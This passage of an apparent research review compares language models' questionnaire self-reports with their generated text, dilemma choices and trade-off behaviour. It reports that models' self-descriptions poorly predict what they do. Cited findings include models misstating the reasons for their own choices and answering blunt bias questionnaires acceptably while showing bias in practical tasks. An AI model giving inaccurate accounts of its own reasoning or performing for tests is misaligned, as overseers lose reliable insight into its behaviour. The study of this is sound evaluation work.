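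Comparing models before and after instruction training gives better evidence that training shapes how they describe themselves. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares four base models with their instruction-trained versions. Because base models can't reliably complete a questionnaire, the paper uses the probabilities of the numbered options for both versions. On the six-point scale, training raised average ratings by 1.08 points for benevolence and 0.98 points for universalism. Neither rating changed much for Qwen 2.5 7B.

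Unlike the questionnaire scores, the text scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness (a personality trait) showed no overall increase. They rose in seven of 12 comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Training did affect the text consistently, since the pattern of changes across the ten values was similar in all four pairs (0.78 on average, where 1 would be identical). But within a pair, the changes in the text were almost unrelated to the changes in the questionnaire (−0.10). Instruction training apparently taught the models to describe themselves as more caring, and separately changed which answers were probable. The evidence from four pairs by two developers isn't conclusive, but noise can't easily explain why the text changed so similarly in every pair.

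### Personas that change the questionnaire but not the text

If a questionnaire measures something that also guides a model's text, changing the questionnaire profile should change the text in the same direction. The researchers tested this by giving seven of the models demographic personas, eight in all, such as a man, a woman, someone over 80 or someone right-wing. They compared the resulting changes in value scores with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, using the same kind of similarity measure.

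The changes in PVQ-40 scores correlated with the human differences at 0.60 on average, and the changes in PVQ-21 scores at 0.47. For young adults, the correlation reached 0.95. But the changes in generated text correlated with the human differences at −0.03, and they went in the right direction for half of the 80 combinations of persona and value.

This average combines positive and negative correlations. The text changes correlated with the human differences at 0.62 for the female persona and −0.59 for the male one, and at 0.65 for the left-wing persona and −0.69 for the right-wing one. Since men's and women's differences from the overall average point in opposite directions, both gender personas seem to have moved the text towards the values more typical of women. Both political personas likewise seem to have moved it to the left. Perhaps adding a persona has a similar effect on the probabilities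 whoever the persona is.

The questionnaire results are also a problem, because they changed more than three times as much as the corresponding human differences, relative to the spread of the ten values. A model told to be old apparently gives a stereotype of an old person's answers. This also affects how to interpret Serapio-García and colleagues' persona study of personality. Two questionnaires can agree closely across personas even if the personas have little or no effect on other measures, although in that study they did affect the social media posts.

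### Whether these probabilities count as behaviour

All of these results depend on treating the probability of a fixed answer as a measure of how a model behaves. This has a reasonable basis, since a model generates text by sampling from its probabilities, which are therefore closer to what it will write than its descriptions of itself are. The questions also come from real users and advice columns, and the method doesn't rely on an LLM judge to decide which value a reply expresses.

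However, the model never writes the answers, and the probability it gives each one depends on the exact wording. GPT-4o wrote the ready-made answers, and another model might give a low probability to a caring answer in GPT-4o's style while writing equally caring answers in its own. It could even give a higher probability to a selfish answer with more familiar phrasing. The average summed log-probabilities in the study range from about −124 to −346, and a log-probability of −150 corresponds to a chance of roughly 1 in 10<sup>65</sup>. These small numbers aren't a problem by themselves, because any particular long reply is very improbable, including one that the model has just written.

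The researchers ranked these ready-made answers among the model's own replies, with mixed results. The best ready-made answer typically came first out of 15 for both GPT-OSS models but 11th for both Gemma models. The ranking used summed probabilities, so a short ready-made answer could outrank a longer reply that was much more typical of the model.

The paper describes its measure as something between a questionnaire and free generation, which seems right. The probabilities show that a questionnaire profile doesn't carry over to another way of examining the same model, but to learn how often the model gives caring advice, researchers have to collect the advice and rate it.

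### Human ratings of text that models wrote

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* compares questionnaire answers with generated text for 25 models, though it measures behavioural dispositions rather than values. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality inventories, so a poor match with behaviour could have meant that human traits don't suit language models. To avoid this problem, the study uses 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement about its typical behaviour, and in the other 60 it chooses between four replies to a described situation. Every model answered every item 30 times.

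A factor analysis of the 240 ratings produced five dispositions:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging warmly)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution and refusal)
- boldness (originality and confidence)
- verbosity (unrequested disclaimers, introductions and offers of help)

The models also replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, producing 2,500 replies. One prompt asked for restaurant recommendations, which let the model be opinionated without requiring it. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five dispositions, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. No judge rated a model from its own provider.

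These are the correlations across the 25 models. The last column gives the highest correlation between self-report and human ratings that the reliability of the two measures would allow.

| Disposition | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
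| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, the human ratings have a reliability of 0.62 and the self-reports 0.975, so even if both measured the same thing, they would correlate at only about √(0.62 × 0.975) = 0.78. The observed correlation is −0.14. Noisy ratings can't explain such a large shortfall, particularly since humans and judges agreed on guardedness at 0.63. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

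Averaged over the five dispositions, the correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This interval is much more informative than the one for any single disposition, and it rules out moderate agreement on average for these models and prompts. However, it would be wider if it accounted for the relationships between models in the same family.

Verbosity is the partial exception, at 71% of the ceiling, although its wide interval includes zero. When the study compared the models separately for each prompt, the correlation was positive for 13 of 20 prompts and averaged 0.22 (*p* = 0.008), so some real agreement seems likely. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies, and at 0.35 with how often the model offered further help. Models that rate themselves as verbose may add more unrequested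 extras without writing much more overall.

The choice of prompts may have made agreement harder to find. Only four of the 20 prompts targeted each disposition, and a request for restaurant recommendations gives a model little occasion to be guarded. On the four prompts that targeted guardedness, the correlation with self-report was 0.35, compared with −0.14 across all 20. The interval ran from −0.05 to 0.62, so the positive correlation may be due to chance. On the four responsiveness prompts, however, the correlation was −0.42, and the human ratings had a reliability of about zero. Adding prompts for each disposition would help more here than adding raters.

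The two kinds of self-report also disagree with each other. The 240 direct ratings and the 60 situations covered the same 12 topics, yet their scores correlated at −0.07 on average across models. The situations had only five items per topic, so noise may explain some of this. But if a model describes itself differently when it has to choose between replies, the gap between self-report and generated text may be one case of a more general dependence on format, as in Hung's study of preferences, rather than simply a gap between words and behaviour.

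### What LLM judges may share with self-report

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human raters' ratings. In a study without human raters, the 0.53 would look like good evidence for the questionnaire. The judges and the questionnaire may both reflect an idea, learned in training, of how a helpful assistant sounds. A model that has learned to describe itself as that kind of assistant may also write in a style that the judges rate highly.

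Obvious features of style don't explain the association, which rose to 0.67 after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The judges' verbosity ratings did depend heavily on length, correlating with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Agreement between judges wouldn't reveal a bias they all share.

The evidence for such a bias is still weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is significant (*p* = 0.042) only before correcting for testing five dispositions, and self-report was nearly unrelated to the judges' ratings of the other four. An earlier version of the analysis made the evidence look stronger because it failed to reverse-score some items. For guardedness, the faulty score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one.

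LLM judges score most of the free text in research on values. If a judge scored a model as benevolent because it used warm phrases, the judge's scores would agree with a questionnaire that rewards similar phrases. A multitrait-multimethod study could detect this by having people rate a sample of the replies and checking whether their ratings agree with the questionnaire as closely as the judge's scores do.

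### Questionnaires against practical tasks

The dispositions in that study are mostly matters of style. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) studied sexism, racism and morality in 17 models. For each, they compared an established questionnaire with a task that people might give a chatbot. None of these is a Schwartz value, although the moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity) come close.

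| Construct | Task | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Writing reference letters for men and women | Differences in stereotyped words |
| Racism | Recommending neighbourhoods to users who differ only in race | How much better off the areas suggested to white users are |
| Morality | Giving advice on a dilemma | Whether the advice supports a moral foundation |

The correlations between questionnaire scores and task results ranged from negative to weakly positive. For sexism and racism, models that appeared less biased on the questionnaire tended to show more bias on the task. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but described female candidates as warm and generous in its letters. In the racism comparison, larger models within a family tended to get better questionnaire scores but show more bias in their recommendations.

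Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. An item claiming that women are too easily offended is easy to recognise as a test of sexism. If developers have trained larger models more heavily to reject openly prejudiced statements without changing subtler habits, socially desirable answering could produce a negative correlation.

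It is harder to conclude from this result that questionnaires fail in general, because each construct has only one task. A model may show bias in housing advice but not in hiring advice. Differences in the wording of a reference letter are also a narrow measure of sexism. Only 16 models completed the tasks, so a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant. The consistent lack of clear positive correlations is more convincing than any single negative correlation.

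Scores on the questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people. Racism and sexism correlated at 0.47, authority and benevolent sexism (seeing women as pure but in need of protection) at 0.43, and fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. Jung and colleagues count these as convergent validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's terms they are correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. A tendency to give acceptable answers could lower racism and sexism scores and raise fairness scores. This would produce the first and third correlations even if the tendency had no effect on behaviour.

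The models' questionnaire answers also depended on layout. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers to the sexism items when the answer options were reversed. Rephrasing the items had less effect, and most models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 people. Poor reliability therefore can't explain the whole mismatch, but it could explain part of it for the weaker models.

### Values in text written under conflict

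*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (September 2026) also measures Schwartz's values. Ten models answered the PVQ-40 and then responded to 1,440 questions in which two values conflict, such as one about a government's plan to prevent terrorism by monitoring everyone's data. GPT-4o wrote the questions from 36 templates and scored the replies on all ten values, using the PVQ's six-point scale. The researchers centred both sets of scores.

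Compared with the questionnaire, several values became more or less important in nearly every model:

| Value | Average change (points) | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

The researchers interpret this as a shift from abstract ideals to practical priorities. That fits the rise of benevolence, which concerns people one knows, and the fall of universalism. It fits the changes in the other values less well. Tradition and conformity are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, and the study compared both with the same three opposing values (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), yet tradition rose sharply and conformity fell. The details of the scenarios may matter more than how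 abstract the questions are. In a story, for example, respecting a family custom may sound more sympathetic than giving in to social pressure.

These changes also don't show that the questionnaire fails to distinguish between models. The average changes belong to the value × instrument component, so they lower the agreement between a model's two profiles, but a researcher who wants to know which model puts the most weight on tradition can ignore them.

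The results for power show why it is risky to correct questionnaires for a supposed bias. Power fell in nine of ten models in the conflict study, but in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* it ranked higher in the text scores than in the PVQ-40 for all eight models. The second result was partly inevitable, because seven of those eight models put power last in the questionnaire, so its rank could only rise or stay the same. The conflict study used centred scores, which can fall even if a value is already last. Neither result shows how far to adjust a model's power rating.

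The conflict study also compared its LLM judge with three human annotators. The correlations between human and LLM ratings were between 0.74 and 0.80, about as high as those between the humans, which supports the judge's scores for individual replies. The study also reports a correlation of 0.87 between GPT-4o's PVQ scores and the models' own ratings. This is much weaker support, because a judge and a self-report can agree for reasons unrelated to how people would read the text.

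### Comparing the results

| Study | Cases | Construct | Methods | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires* | Ten values within each of eight models | Values | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 |
| Same | Same | Values | PVQ-40 and answer probabilities | 0.31 (−0.04 per token) |
| Same | Same | Values | PVQ-21 and answer probabilities | 0.28 (−0.16 per token) |
| Same | Five traits within each of eight models | Personality | Two inventories and answer probabilities | 0.26 and 0.11 |
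| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* | 25 models | Dispositions | Self-report and human ratings of text | 0.09 |
| Same | 25 models | Dispositions | Self-report and LLM judges | 0.13 |
| Same | 25 models | Dispositions | Human ratings and LLM judges | 0.51 |
| Jung and colleagues | 16 models | Sexism, racism, morality | Questionnaires and practical tasks | Negative to weakly positive |
| *Probing the Structure and Dynamics* | Ten models | Values | PVQ-40 and text written under conflict | Average changes from −0.99 to +0.78 points |

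The 0.31 for values can't be compared with the 0.09 for dispositions, because the first is a correlation across the values in one model's profile and the second is a correlation across models. The changes in the last row are in scale points, so they can't be compared with any of the correlations. The two studies that report correlations across models measure similar kinds of agreement, but one covers writing style and the other covers prejudice and morality. No row gives a correlation across models between questionnaire scores for a Schwartz value and human ratings of that value in the models' text.

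## How well stated values agree with dilemma choices and trade-offs

Choices are easier to score than free text because the researcher only has to record which option the model picked. Many researchers have therefore used them to test whether a model follows its stated priorities in concrete cases.

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison, using moral foundations rather than Schwartz values. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered a questionnaire about which considerations matter in moral judgment, such as whether someone acted unfairly. They also rated how wrong people's behaviour was in 68 short vignettes, such as one about a runner who takes a shortcut to win a marathon. Each model completed both tasks 200 times, minus some invalid runs.

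The models' questionnaire scores explained at most about 10% of the variance in the ratings for any group of vignettes, compared with 17–38% in people. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models were hypocrites, but their design can't support that conclusion. They treated every run as a separate participant, and runs of one model differ only through random sampling and question order. Even perfectly stable moral priorities would explain little of the variation between runs.

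The human figures are more useful. They correspond to correlations of about 0.41 to 0.62, so a language model questionnaire that correlated with concrete judgments at 0.50 would perform as well as a good questionnaire for humans.

### Ten models and 47 people on the same dilemmas

In January 2026, Huang and colleagues compared ten language models' answers to the 40-item PVQ with their choices in the VALACT-15K dilemmas. Five of the models came from US developers and five from Chinese developers. Nine answered all 15,000 questions, while Grok-4 answered a tenth of them because it was slow and expensive. The researchers also recruited 55 people who were born and lived in the United States. Each completed the PVQ and then about 110 of the dilemmas. The analysis included the 47 who passed enough attention checks.

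The dilemma score for a value was the share of questions in which the respondent picked that value's action, minus the 10% expected from random choice. Each respondent had two profiles of ten numbers, one from the dilemma scores and one from centred PVQ ratings. The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

Neither random output nor confusion about the options explains the models' low figure well. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or 1.0 didn't significantly change the choices of the four models the researchers retested. When the researchers named a value and asked for the matching action, those four models were right 88.7% of the time.

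The human figure weakens the case that this gap is peculiar to language models. If people's ratings also agree poorly with their choices, the two instruments may measure different things. In the PVQ prompts, the model rates how well a portrait fits it, while in the dilemma prompts it chooses the best or most appropriate action in a stranger's situation. Someone who cares a lot about tradition could still think it better for the mother in the co-parenting example to propose a meeting than to remind the father of family traditions.

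The options also differ in quality as advice. If one of the four is clearly more sensible, most respondents will pick it whatever they value. Consistent with this, the models' dilemma profiles correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, and their average profile correlated with the people's average at 0.99. Shared values could also explain this agreement, but they don't easily explain why Gemini made almost exactly the same choices as the other models. Its PVQ profile correlated with theirs at only 0.70 on average, whereas the correlations among the other models all exceeded 0.85.

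### How much the human figure can support

The people's correlation of 0.41 is weaker evidence than a sample of 47 suggests. Huang and colleagues took both this figure and the models' 0.32 from a matrix of average profiles, although they also call the 0.32 a "mean correlation". If 0.41 compares the people's average PVQ profile with their average choices, it is calculated across ten values rather than 47 people. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.30 to 0.83 for people and from −0.39 to 0.79 for models. The study can't show that people are more consistent than models, or even that either pair of profiles is related.

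The average PVQ profiles of people and models correlated at 0.91, and their average choices at 0.99, so both figures compare nearly the same pair of profiles. The figures are therefore also not independent, and finding a similar gap in people is weaker confirmation than it seems.

If 0.41 were instead the average of 47 correlations, one per person, with a standard deviation of 0.35, the interval would run from 0.31 to 0.51. That would be good evidence of modest agreement in people, but the models' 0.32 would still fall inside that interval.

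The researchers justify their sample size by calculating that 43 people are enough to estimate, to within 15 percentage points, how often a population chooses a value. That calculation doesn't show how precisely the sample estimates a correlation. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. If half the participants made choices that closely matched their ratings and the other half did the opposite, the averages could still correlate at 0.41.

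Individual people's scores were noisy too. People gave the same answer to a repeated dilemma 69.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. If a person's true share for a value is 10%, the observed share after 107 questions could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%. For a model that answers 15,000 questions, the range is about 9.5% to 10.5%. This difference in test length explains some of the contrast the paper claims between people's widely varying values (their profiles correlated with one another at −0.79 to 0.98) and models' nearly uniform ones. Scoring each model on a random 107 questions would make the comparison fairer.

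A better human benchmark would use tasks in which people's choices are already known to correlate with their questionnaire answers. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this for personality in *ActTraitBench*. They rewrote or replaced scenarios over three rounds until people's decisions in all 11 scenarios correlated significantly with their questionnaire answers. In the final set, decisions and questionnaire answers for the same trait correlated at 0.38 to 0.56 across 94 people.

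These figures are too high because the tasks were selected for their correlations, and the scoring may inflate them further. Participants chose a number from 0 to 99 and then explained it. GPT-5.4 scored both the number and the explanation, using instructions that included items from the questionnaire. An explanation such as "I like being around people" therefore partly repeated a questionnaire answer. Still, if a model's choices on these tasks don't match its self-report, the tasks are less likely to be the reason than in VALACT-15K.

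Yang and colleagues measured the gap as the average squared difference between self-report and decision scores. By this measure, a model with no distinct personality can look very consistent. Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 0.189, much smaller than the human 0.445, because nearly all its scores were close to the midpoint of the scale. Scores close to the midpoint would not by themselves produce a high correlation.

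### Forced answers and neutral answers

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 value classes, changing only whether the models could decline to choose. Chiu and colleagues had derived these classes from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Some, such as care, resemble Schwartz's values, while others, such as adaptability, are closer to working principles for an AI.

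To produce the stated ranking, the researchers asked the models which of two named values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority. They used every ordered pair and five wordings, and ranked the values by the share of comparisons each won. To produce the revealed ranking, they had the models choose between two actions in each of 3,000 AIRiskDilemmas and calculated Elo ratings from the values' wins and losses. They then correlated the two rankings.

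In the expanded format, a model could also say that the two options were equal or that the answer depended on the situation. The researchers recorded these neutral answers but left them out of the rankings.

| Stated comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher across models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
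| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise occurs because a forced answer counts as much in the ranking as a firm preference, even when the model has no real preference between the two values. In that case, the answer depends on something arbitrary, such as which value comes first in the question.

Suppose a model compares truthfulness with each of the other 15 values. It has a firm preference in five comparisons and chooses truthfulness in all five. In the other ten its answers are arbitrary, and truthfulness happens to win three. Truthfulness therefore wins 8 of 15 comparisons, or 53%. Creativity wins only one of its four firm comparisons but eight of its 11 arbitrary ones, or 60% overall, so it ranks higher. If the model can give neutral answers, the arbitrary comparisons drop out, and truthfulness leads by 100% to 25%. The new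 ranking better reflects the model's firm preferences, so it is more likely to match the model's choices.

There were many neutral answers to remove. In the stated comparisons, they made up between 48.2% and 100% of a model's answers.

Removing neutral answers from the dilemmas has the opposite effect, because too few decisions remain. Two of the Mistral models gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just below that limit would have chosen an action in only about 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. Thirty choices are too few to rank 16 values reliably, especially as each action usually stands for several values at once. The remaining dilemmas are also unusual, since the model gave neutral answers to nearly all the others.

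The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that these models act against their stated values. With so few decisions, a revealed ranking is mostly noise. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values correlate beyond ±0.5 about one time in 20, so we should also expect some clearly negative results.

The dilemmas encourage neutral answers. Didenko and colleagues point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote AIRiskDilemmas, was told to make each one hard to decide, with no definite answer. "It depends" is a reasonable reply to such a question, but it may also be a safe-sounding option that some models pick by default. In that case, the expanded format replaces one method effect (arbitrary forced choices) with another.

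### What one correlation says about a model

Llama 3.1 405B could be described as inconsistent based on the correlation of 0.2 or as fairly consistent based on the 0.7, although its dilemma choices were the same in both calculations. The correlation depends on both the model and the protocol. It is still useful, because each protocol answers a different question. A company whose agent must act without asking for clarification may want to know whether the model's firm stated preferences predict its forced choices, which the second condition tests. Someone asking whether the model has a complete ranking of its values should look first at the neutral answers.

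Comparisons between models are just as sensitive to the protocol. For 16 of the models, Mahajan and colleagues correlated value agreement with a general index of capability. The correlation was −0.20 with forced answers on both sides, 0.58 with neutral answers allowed only in the stated comparisons, and −0.04 with neutral answers allowed on both sides. Only the 0.58 was significant (*p* = 0.02), and it fell to 0.42 (*p* = 0.11) when calculated from the scores themselves instead of their ranks. A researcher who ran only the second condition could conclude that more capable models make choices that agree better with their stated values.

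The researchers also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt and telling it to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. This helped a few small models, including Gemma 3 4B, but many others did worse, including the Claude models, which did so consistently. Perhaps 16 priorities are too many for a prompt. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method improved agreement by about 23% for three values but only 4% for six.

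The value labels are another possible reason. A model told to put protection first has to decide which action protects people. In the dilemma about exaggerated claims for a drug, it may report the exaggeration to protect patients from a bad treatment. If silence is labeled as the action that protects sick children, the model will lose points for following its ranking. Asking the models to label the actions before choosing would show how often this happens.

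### Stated values and the reasons models give

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose across cultural and social scenarios. Alignment rates were mostly below 0.25, even for models that did well on ordinary benchmarks. The highest was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini. That model is now old, as is GPT-3.5-turbo, which the paper uses as an example of low alignment.

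The alignment rate of 0.653 measures how often answers match, while the 0.32 from VALACT-15K is a correlation, so the two can't be compared. To interpret an alignment rate, readers also need to know how often unrelated answers would match. For example, if a model endorses a value in 90% of questions and chooses the corresponding action in half of them, its statements and actions would match half the time even if they were unrelated. Yang and colleagues also object that the study's behavioural labels were synthetic and weren't strictly compared with human data. Shen and colleagues themselves say their findings need further validation.

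Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, avoided the problem of labels by making up options with visible attributes. The attributes aren't general values, but the study shows how well a model can identify what drove a particular choice. In one set of problems, a model picked one of two drugs and named the attribute that mattered most. The drugs were low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each was better than the other on at least one of these. Other problems involved public policies and software.

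For each model and topic, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ β<sub>f</sub> × (A's level on attribute *f* − B's level)

Suppose β<sub>0</sub> is 0 and the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.4 for adherence and 0.3 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety, two levels better on adherence and equal on durability. The contributions are +1.2, −0.8, +0.8 and 0, which add up to 1.2, so the model should choose A 77% of the time. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so it is the inferred driver. If the model chooses A but its stated reason is that adherence mattered most, that reason doesn't match the inferred driver.

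The regressions predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems, so the models weighed the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to be driving its choices only 61.0% of the time. This match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software problems to 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policy problems. For three of the four model families, the rate was higher with extended reasoning on every topic. For the fourth, Ministral, it was lower, though its reasoning version was a separately trained model.

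A mismatch can mean that two attributes mattered almost equally. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two contributions, the attribute the model named differed from the one that drove its actual choice 42.0% of the time. In the quarter with the largest gap, the rate was 11.0%. As in the comparisons of named values, much of the disagreement comes from weak preferences.

The researchers took 314 cases, from three settings, in which the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the one inferred by regression. They then removed one of the two attributes from the description. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The regression therefore identified what the choice depended on better than the model did, at least in these artificial problems. If a model can misreport why it just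 made a choice, there is little reason to expect its answers to a general questionnaire to be more accurate.

### Why agreement was stronger in a virtual environment

Tagliabue and Dung's "robust correlations" concern the conversation topics three Claude models preferred. The researchers first asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 favoured subjects such as AI and creativity.

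Each model then moved around a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could choose which letters to read, but it had to answer every letter it read.

In two further conditions, rooms charged or paid coins on entry once the model had read four letters. In the first, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the room with criticism cost 2. In the second, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the room with criticism paid 20. This table shows the share of letters that came from the favourite room, where 25% would mean no preference. Each figure is based on ten sessions.

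| Model | Free choice | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | About 19% |

With free choice, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly behaved as they had said they would. Opus 4 started in its favourite room in nine of ten sessions, and Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. With fees, both still read more letters there than in any other room, although Sonnet 4's lead almost disappeared (an average of 3.8 letters, against 3.6 in the room with criticism). With rewards, only Opus 4 kept its preference, and only narrowly (3.6 letters to 3.3).

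Sonnet 3.7 showed no clear preference in its behaviour when it could choose freely. Its stated interests were also spread more evenly than the other models' when the question offered it "complete freedom", so its statements and behaviour are arguably consistent.

The agreement was stronger partly because the statements and the choices concerned the same topics. The researchers wrote the letters in the favourite room around the topics each model had named. By contrast, a PVQ portrait describes caring for others in general, and many other considerations can affect a choice in a dilemma about one family's argument without contradicting the portrait.

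The choice was also much easier than ranking ten or 16 attractive values, because a model that likes philosophical questions only had to prefer them to repetitive tasks and insults. The experiment checked only the model's first choice, so it provides little evidence about the rest of a preference ranking. For example, it couldn't show whether a model that ranked coding above repetitive work would also choose coding more often.

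The models matter too. The two that behaved as predicted, out of three, both belong to the Claude 4 family. Their stated values might match their choices as closely in other tests, or models from other developers might do as well in this one. However, Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the ten models Huang and colleagues tested, and it made almost the same dilemma choices as the other nine. The task therefore seems to explain more of the difference between the two studies' results than the model does, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

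The coin results are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they look. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a model shows a strong preference if it keeps visiting its favourite room at ten times the price of the cheapest one. But the models began with 200 coins, enough to enter the favourite room ten times, and could read every letter in it after paying once. Nobody told them what the coins were for, and a rise in price can't measure how much a model will give up if the currency has no clear use. Sonnet 4 also apparently didn't understand that it could stay in a room without paying again, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it hadn't.

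The model also earned rewards for entering a room, whether or not it read the letters there. In several sessions, a model ended up going in and out of the highest-paying room to collect coins, which is little evidence of whether it preferred that room's letters. The test would require a real sacrifice if the model had a fixed number of letters to answer and each favourite counted as more than one.

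Even so, answering the letters makes this experiment more realistic than most. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues that many "revealed" preferences are only stated ones, because nothing happens to the model after it chooses. By that standard, the choices in VALACT-15K and AIRiskDilemmas are also statements about what someone should do. *AI Revealed Preferences* required 20 models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they picked, and found that they preferred similar tasks. It studied only task preferences, so it doesn't show whether a model that rates benevolence highly will do extra work to help someone.

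### The missing study of three or four methods

A search in October 2026 found no study that measured the same values in language models with three or more of the four methods. One search can miss work that uses different terms, but the closest studies all lack something:

| Study | What it measured | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Schwartz values | Survey and dilemmas |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 16 values for AI | Comparisons of named values and dilemmas |
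| *Probing the Structure and Dynamics* | Schwartz values | Survey and free text |
| Zhang, Tan and colleagues | Personality of assigned characters | Survey, scenario choices and free text |
| Hung | Preferences about a model's own circumstances | Stated choices and trade-offs |

The matrix in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* doesn't fill the gap either, because it pairs two questionnaires and doesn't cover values.

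Trade-off data would be the hardest to collect for values. Hung found almost no correlation between forced choices and cost ramps for outcomes such as shutdown, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for benevolence or security. The other three methods would be fairly easy to combine using VALACT-15K. Its 3,000 posts are requests for advice, so a researcher could have each model answer them in its own words, ask people to rate the values in a sample of the answers, and compare those ratings with the existing PVQ scores and choices. The ten models in the original study made choices too similar for correlations across models to mean much, so the researcher would also need models, or fine-tuned variants, that choose differently.

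## Whether the measures tell different values apart

Discriminant validity is harder to show for values than for unrelated traits, whose scores should barely correlate. In Schwartz's circular model of values, benevolence scores should rise with universalism scores and fall as achievement scores rise. Low correlations everywhere would count against the measures. A researcher has to check whether the correlations follow this pattern.

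### The pattern that a circle predicts

In an idealised circle, the ten values sit 36° apart, and the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. These are the resulting correlations for benevolence:

| Steps from benevolence | Values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Universalism, tradition | 0.81 |
| 2 | Self-direction, conformity | 0.31 |
| 3 | Stimulation, security | −0.31 |
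| 4 | Hedonism, power | −0.81 |
| 5 | Achievement | −1.00 |

The theory specifies only the order of the values, not the distances between them, and measurement error weakens real correlations. But the example still shows why ordinary rules for discriminant validity don't suit values. In their personality study, Serapio-García and colleagues required correlations for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by 0.40 on average, ignoring minus signs. Two perfect measures of this circle would fail that test because they would correlate at 1 for the same value and at 0.61 on average for different values, a difference of 0.39. The strong negative correlations that support the theory would count against the measures.

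Neighbouring values are also hard to separate in practice. If survey and free-text benevolence correlate at 0.50, survey benevolence should correlate with free-text universalism at about 0.50 × 0.81, or 0.40. Even with 100 models, chance could easily produce or hide a gap of 0.10.

A general tendency to agree changes the signs of the correlations but not their order. If that tendency accounts for half the variance in every score, neighbours in the idealised circle correlate at 0.90 and opposites at 0. Centring restores the negative correlations but also makes unrelated values correlate negatively, so the useful evidence is *which* values oppose each other.

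One way to test this is to compare Schwartz's order with random ones. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to help detect values in text, includes a control that keeps the circle but shuffles the values around it. The same control would work for correlations. Ten values have 181,440 distinct circular orders, so a computer could try them all and count how many fit the data as well as Schwartz's does.

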